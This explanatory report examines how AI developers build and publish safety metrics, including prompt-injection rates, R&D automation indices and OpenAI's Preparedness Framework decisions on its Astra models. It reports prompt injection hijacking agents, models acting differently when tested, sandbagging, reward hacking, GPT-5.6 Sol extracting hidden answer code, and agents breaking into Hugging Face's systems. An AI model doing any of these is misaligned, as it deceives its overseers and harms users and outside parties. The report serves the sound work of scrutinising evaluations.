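# AI developers' own safety metrics and their use in release and pay decisions

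## What a developer's own safety metric is

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish some of the results as evidence that the release is safe. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A developer-defined metric is a measure of a model's safety or capability for which the model's developer chose the test, the scoring rule and the pass mark. This is not improper, since the developer usually knows the model best and there may be no outside test for a new kind of risk. But each choice can change the result, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot correct for their effects.

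Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report released with a model that also explains the safety reasoning behind the release. Much of that reasoning concerns capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises, in its safety policy, to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open new ones. Anthropic's thresholds include CB-1 and CB-2, which relate to making known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5.

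### From a harm to a published sentence

An AI agent that browses the web for its user can find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page, and may follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Anthropic measures how often it succeeds against its Claude models, and this metric is convenient to follow because much of how it is built is public.

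An attacker who hijacks an agent could, for example, read the user's private mail or spend the user's money. No test before release can measure this harm directly, so the developer instead measures whether the agent carries out a planted instruction. An agent that ignores the instruction but never warns the user passes this test, though another developer might count that as a failure.

A safety metric also depends on the test set. Anthropic's engineering blog explains that in an evaluation, the tester gives a system an input and applies grading logic to the output. Testing an agent also requires tools, a task and an environment to act in, and the environment can change the result. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt against the same model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.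 If Anthropic had published only the coding result, the figure would have been accurate, but the model would have looked immune. The developer also picks which version of the model to test. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on near-final versions of its o1 model rather than the final one. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told CNBC that the later changes were too minor to require new tests, but conceded that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

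Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance on a test, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. On a test of a dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes the model look less able and therefore safer. In the injection test, the attacker makes this effort, and repeated attempts alone raise the attacker's success rate. The security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

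More effort does not remove the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change how the model behaves. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found such changes in its own models and thinks the models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as writing that its GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than the model before it. A model looks safer than it is if it behaves well only during tests, which inflates its behaviour score, or if it holds back on tests of dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging), which lowers its capability score.

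The developer then needs a scoring rule. For a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional attackers make ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. VentureBeat describes two rates that Anthropic published for the same runs: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded, which can never be lower than the first. VentureBeat's headline figure of 31.5% before safeguards has to be a share of attempts, since no whole number of environments out of 129 comes to 31.5%. Smaller choices matter too. In a November 2026 post on safety testing, Anthropic warned that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and on how the answer options are arranged, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

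Someone must also decide what result is good enough. Some pass marks are numbers. For AI research ability, Anthropic asks whether its measures show a sustained twofold acceleration in development that it can attribute to AI. Other pass marks are judgements. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 on the grounds that it "differed only modestly" from an earlier model and did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying. Such a judgement may well be better than an arbitrary number, but an outsider cannot recompute it.

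The company makes the release decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. It says the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card tells the public that the model "performed similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. That sentence omits the environments, the number of tries and the scoring rule. It compares the model with the company's own previous model, not with any level of acceptable risk. Anthropic acknowledged in the November post that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

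### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and effort

The metrics that developers present as safety metrics measure different things. A capability metric measures what a model can do. For example, Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of its tasks on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on enterprise software. A behaviour metric measures what a model does when it could do otherwise. On a second test, the same model stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. An average of the two scores would mean very little, because a high score is a reason for caution on the first test but reassuring on the second.

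A safeguard metric measures the defences around a model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attackers trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning had a success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the safeguards. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.8 allows a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same. Single attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards (a behaviour metric) and 2.09% with them (a safeguard metric).

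Effort metrics measure what the company puts in, such as the share of its computing power that it uses for safety research. They are easy to state, and a finance department could check them. But the share can double without the model becoming any safer, and it can fall just because the company's total computing power grew faster than the amount used for safety research.

### Validity, reliability and comparability

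A metric is valid if its score tracks what it is meant to measure. For abstract qualities such as safety, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this construct validity and describes it as "having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon". Refusal rate is a plausible safety metric that can lack construct validity. A model that declines every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without help or a referral. Anthropic uses this example in its November post and recommends that developers also count how often a model turns away harmless requests.

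The format of a test can also make its results less valid. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on a single exchange with the model, although people often extract harmful material by escalating their requests gradually. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

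A metric with weak validity can still support a decision to add precautions, though it is much harder to see how it could support a decision to relax them. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined developers' biological-risk tests and concluded that they are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons, largely because the tests provide limited information. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stronger precautions.

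A test is reliable if it gives about the same score when someone repeats it. Without an estimate of the random variation, a reader cannot tell an improvement from noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reliable test can still be invalid. The refusal test above, for example, might return 98% every time without the model being any more helpful to the person in crisis.

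Two scores are comparable when they come from the same measurement, so that any difference between them reflects a difference between the models. Scores in system cards mostly don't meet this standard. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that sections, metrics and risk categories differ from company to company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' safety policies, left out model cards partly because their depth varies even between models from one company. An outsider can produce comparable scores by running the same test on every company's models. Gray Swan did this for reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task, and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports. These rates can be compared with one another, but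 whether the 25 test scenarios represent ordinary use is a question of validity.

### Counting failures

Two examples with invented numbers show how much a safety metric depends on how it is calculated. In the first, a developer runs an old and a new model through 1,000 test sessions each and logs every action. The new model's sessions are longer.

| Invented test logs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
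| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Forbidden actions | 60 | 90 |
| Sessions with at least one forbidden action | 40 | 60 |
| Failure rate per session | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Failure rate per action | 0.12% | 0.09% |

The new model is 50% worse than the old one per session but 25% better per action. The developer could truthfully publish either result from the same logs. If one forbidden action is enough to do the damage, the session rate is closer to the risk a user faces. The action rate is useful when tasks differ in length, but a model can lower it just by taking more small, harmless steps.

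The second example concerns a perfect score. A developer runs 300 independent trials of a model and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves standing at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

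If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. A model that fails once in 200 trials on average would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time. A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a claim of one in 10,000.

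The same limit applies to real results. Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Running more attempts in each scenario helps less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 show how wrong that assumption can be. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Presumably some targets were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt, in which case the relevant *n* is closer to the number of different scenarios than to the number of attempts.

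### When a decision hangs on the number

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In an invented example, a model's refusal rate rises from 92% to 97%. If the safety team only monitors the rate, the model has probably become better at turning down dangerous requests, since nobody had a reason to raise the rate in any other way. But if a launch or a manager's bonus depends on reaching 97%, a team at 95% a week before the deadline can quickly raise the rate by training the model to refuse every request that touches on the subject, harmless or not. The rate then rises to 99%. Nobody has lied, and the test is as reliable as before, but the rate is no longer a valid measure of the model's safety.

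The same pressure affects every earlier choice. A team can count per action instead of per session, or stop after ten attack attempts instead of a hundred, and both choices are defensible. With a capability threshold, developers have an incentive to get a low score because it spares them extra safeguards, and the easiest way to get one is to put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. This is a prediction about incentives, and showing that a particular company gave in to them requires evidence from that case. Better documentation would not fully solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for uniform reporting of tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers pass off complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. Defining what a test should measure before running it, as Anthropic advises, gives more protection, at least where outsiders can see that the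 definition came first.

Redwood Research expects future deployment decisions to depend more on assessments of whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. It therefore matters which metrics a company acts on and which it only monitors, and companies sometimes distinguish the two. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates "evaluations used to assess" a threshold from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI began posting safety results on a public web page in May 2025, but said only that it used them internally "as one part of our decision making", without specifying how large a part.

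## How Anthropic and OpenAI measure automated AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their current models to help build the next ones. The faster this makes research, the less time anyone has to study a model's dangers before a stronger one arrives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. In September 2026, both companies published measures of their progress in automating AI research. Anthropic reported a percentage, while OpenAI said it had reached a goal. The two claims concern nearly the same activity, but neither can be converted into the other.

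### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
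| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for instance to look something up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person joins them up |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

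According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had its own models rate Slack messages and other internal work records on this scale. The company reported that the share of its AI research and development at level 4, where Claude "leads", rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

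The 26% includes work at level 4, where a person still sets the task, can step in when it goes wrong and approves the result, so it is not the share of research that Claude does alone. The rise is also steep partly because of where Anthropic set the threshold. If all of the work had been at level 3 in February and 26% of it had moved up one level by August, the index would have risen from 0% to 26%, but the average level would have risen only from 3 to 3.26.

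A share of work also depends on the weight given to each task. A week spent planning an experiment could count the same as a five-minute repair, or several hundred times as much if tasks are weighted by time. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the scale and the resulting share but not the weights.

The choice of rater also matters. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", even though people made them. A Claude model that rates Claude's work might misjudge it in the same direction every time. If Anthropic switches to a newer rating model, some of the next change in the index could come from the switch. Work that leaves little written trace, such as a conversation about which idea to try next, is presumably harder to rate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work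 and the lack of a standard method. People could check the ratings by scoring a sample of the same records without seeing the model's answers. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators with internal access will monitor the metrics.

That post presents the index alongside measurements of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked over 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lenient. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. This is an effort metric, and Anthropic warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of a laboratory's attention to safety.

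### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met a goal it set the previous autumn to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works under a person's direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

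The definition doesn't specify how many of the tasks the system must complete or how much help it may receive. OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements", but it doesn't identify a measurement that would have given a different result if the company had fallen short. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the published evidence fits the definition, but they can't repeat a test.

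Much of that evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use its models. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWEEK's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the count. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though OpenAI notes that its available computing power had grown too.

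The most informative result is how often agents complete researchers' requests. OpenAI sorted requests by how long a person would need to complete them, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

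This is consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction by definition, but it limits what the claim can mean. The percentage also covers only successful tasks. If researchers gave agents a hypothetical 100 such tasks and 60 succeeded, 32 of them with help, then agents completed 28 of the 100 unaided. An intervention may be anything from a one-word answer to rescuing a failing attempt, and all interventions count equally. The percentage is for tasks of four to eight hours, which is at most one working day, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days. The text of OpenAI's post gives no intervention rate for tasks of that length.

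OpenAI does not connect the intern claim to a release decision or to the Preparedness Framework's threshold for AI self-improvement. The same post describes restrictions on research, which followed a security incident in July and early evidence about a model's cyber abilities.

### Why the two results do not share a scale

Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on the same Epoch AI document. Anthropic used its levels of automation, while OpenAI used its list of research activities to sort the tokens (small units of text) that OpenAI's coding agents produced. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of those tokens. That fraction is hard to interpret, because a decision that redirects a month of work may take only a few sentences.

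| | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's research intern |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 26% of research work at "leads" | Goal reached |
| Work covered | The company's AI research and development, as its records show it | Well-defined tasks that people give to agents |
| Who judges | Anthropic's own models | OpenAI, partly with an AI classifier |
| Human help | Supervision, correction and approval allowed at level 4 | Direction allowed, amount unspecified |
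| Numerical pass mark | None | None |

If an agent completes most of a six-hour task after a researcher corrects it once, the work could count as AI-led on Anthropic's scale, because level 4 allows for correction. In OpenAI's figures it would count as a success that needed intervention. The same event would raise Anthropic's number but make OpenAI's system look less independent. The two companies also measure different pools of work. OpenAI's success rates cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably in part because they expected an agent to manage them, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all research work, including tasks that nobody would delegate.

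Comparing the companies would require the same rater to score a sample of work from both, using the same rules and weights. Anthropic argues that other laboratories could publish comparable measurements, but Epoch AI's shared vocabulary is only a first step toward making them comparable.

### Shares of code

Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The Decoder covered the same report with a headline figure of over 90%. Whether the total includes unmerged code can easily make this much difference, because researchers write many scripts and experiments that they run once and never merge.

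Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is old, but it shows another way to count, as a share of new code. Earlier that year, Google engineers had published a narrower formula for code completion, which divides the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. The numerator includes every accepted character, even those the programmer later rewrites.

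None of these shares measures how much useful work AI did. Suppose a team builds ten equally useful features. An agent writes five of them in 300 lines each, and people write the other five in 100 lines each. AI has written 75% of the lines but built half of the features. A code share also doesn't show who decided what to build. Claude could write nearly all of a program at level 3, with a person directing each step, so a code share above 80% can coexist with a "leads" share of 26%. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that the amount of code is easy to collect but its relation to research progress is uncertain.

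### The test of twofold acceleration

The index has no threshold. Anthropic's safety assessments instead depend on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the speed of development. In August 2026 the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

To estimate the acceleration, Anthropic first gives each model a single score, using an adapted version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The index uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models which took different tests can be placed on the same scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests,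 and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Anthropic then plots the scores against time and divides the recent rate of growth by the earlier one. The last and hardest step is to work out how much of the change AI caused.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, carried out this exercise with access to Anthropic's internal data and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra speed, the acceleration due to AI is

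1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the interval and 2.4 at the upper end, even before allowing for error in the 80%. The best estimate therefore falls short of a doubling, but the data do not exclude one. Ajeya Cotra of METR reached a firmer conclusion, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

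A claim that research is "twice as fast" needs a baseline. Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to the same research without it, but nobody can observe the research without AI. METR's ratio compares recent progress with progress before October 2025, and could understate the full effect of AI because AI was already giving some help in that earlier period. The ratio could also overstate the effect since, as METR notes, growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

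In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The gap between individual and overall speed also explains how the automation index can keep rising while the twofold test remains unmet. Suppose AI makes the work it leads five times as fast and the work it collaborates on one and a half times as fast, while 10% of the work gets no faster. These speeds are invented, and each share of the work is measured by the time it would take without AI.

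| Work led by AI | Work with AI collaborating | Work without a speed-up | Time needed | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 1.43× |
| 26% | 64% | 10% | 58% | 1.73× |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 51% | 1.95× |

In the table, the share of work that AI leads rises from zero to 40%, but the work as a whole is still less than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. Research also has to wait for computing power, which the table leaves out. Conversely, a large gain in collaborative work could double the speed without changing the share that AI leads. Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of the progress came from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions.

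Published estimates of acceleration have risen quickly. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the later card for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 from METR. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so the increase does not show that research sped up between the two publications. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could have validly argued that progress was steady except for a single jump with Claude Mythos. Outsiders could not have tested that argument because the scores that count against it came from internal models.

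Infobae's account of METR's findings includes no new value for the automation index and no change to its definition. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a further company report on the speed of progress and on Anthropic's position under its own policy. OpenAI said in September that it would continue to refine its methods. If either company changes a definition, readers will need the earlier figures restated. Anthropic could do this by rating its February records again under the new rules.

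### One model, three scores

Outside evaluators also have to make these choices. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. To estimate it, an evaluator records successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to them and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

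METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
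|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts by the same model. For example, suppose 20 tasks would each take a person 30 hours, and the model solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the horizon is shorter than 30 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the horizon is longer than 30 hours. If the evaluator discards the eight attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 30 hours.

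Each rule has a drawback. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information, and the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

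METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, because the result depended too heavily on how well it detected cheating and how it treated the cases it found. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. In addition, the tests have too few suitable tasks at this level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that an earlier result of "at least" 16 hours was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that, and so is the top of the interval for the lowest estimate. The ranking of models also depends on how cheating is treated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

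METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Publishing imperfect measures early

OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says it published them to inform the public, encourage other companies to disclose theirs and help the field move towards shared standards. It also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic similarly argues that laboratories know much more than the public about how they develop models, and that regular figures would narrow the gap. This argument has some force because, without the companies' figures, outsiders would have only public tests, which Anthropic points out cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. A crude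 measure that a company repeats in the same way can also show a change of direction, even if its absolute level means little.

Critics question what the companies measure and whether they should grade themselves. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, and that most of its evidence concerns spending. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), considers the results on OpenAI's real research tasks flat, whereas OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose within difficulty levels.

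The two readings need not conflict. Suppose that in January 80 of 100 tasks are easy and 20 are hard, and that agents complete 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. By July researchers trust the agents with more, so half of the tasks are hard, and the success rates have risen to 90% and 50%. The overall rate is 70% in both months, even though the agents have improved on both easy and hard tasks. Whether this explains the actual disagreement depends on the number of tasks at each difficulty level, which OpenAI's text does not give.

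Anthropic also has more reason to be generous when it counts the work that Claude leads than when it estimates how much Claude has sped up research. A high automation share adds no obligations under the company's safety policy and may appeal to investors as it prepares to sell stock, whereas a finding of twofold acceleration would bring stricter obligations.

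## OpenAI's test results and its decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities in a model call for stronger safeguards and who decides on its release. In August and September 2026, the company applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level, and released the model. Later in September, it reportedly shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI documented its decision on GPT-6 Astra at length, but what is publicly known about the GPT-6.1 Astra decision comes mainly from the press.

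### The Preparedness Framework as a procedure

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts these abilities into three categories with two levels each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a dangerous agent without human intervention |
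| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

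A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage before it is released. For each Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a level. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached the level. "Deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, check whether the automated tests are right. A score above an indicative threshold is not enough to place a model at a level, because the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

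The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group also receives a report on the planned safeguards, and the company is supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each one. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI invites outside testers only when it judges that a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

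OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's posts about Astra on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September contain no such announcement. Competitors can also influence a decision through the advisory group, which weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose this step.

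The main gap in the procedure is that the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without saying how small the remaining risk must be. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as clearer than its predecessor, but objects that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". The efficacy thresholds could supply that level, but OpenAI does not promise to publish them.

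Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and appears to have governed both Astra decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on compliance with new laws that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 10 November there was no new version among the nine latest entries on the company's safety news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, which went back to 7 October. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes in an update that OpenAI denies this.

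### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The argument about the Critical level began before Astra. In July, during a security test, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that on "a plain reading" of the framework this model was already Critical. It had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models. The definition of Critical leaves room for disagreement because it gives no number for "many" systems and no standard for how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

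On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which had played no part in the July break-in. It had reached this view the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. The post gives no scores. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and monitored all use of the model as an agent. This followed the framework, under which work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

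Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, so the test results alone do not explain the slowdown.

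OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-day flaws. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

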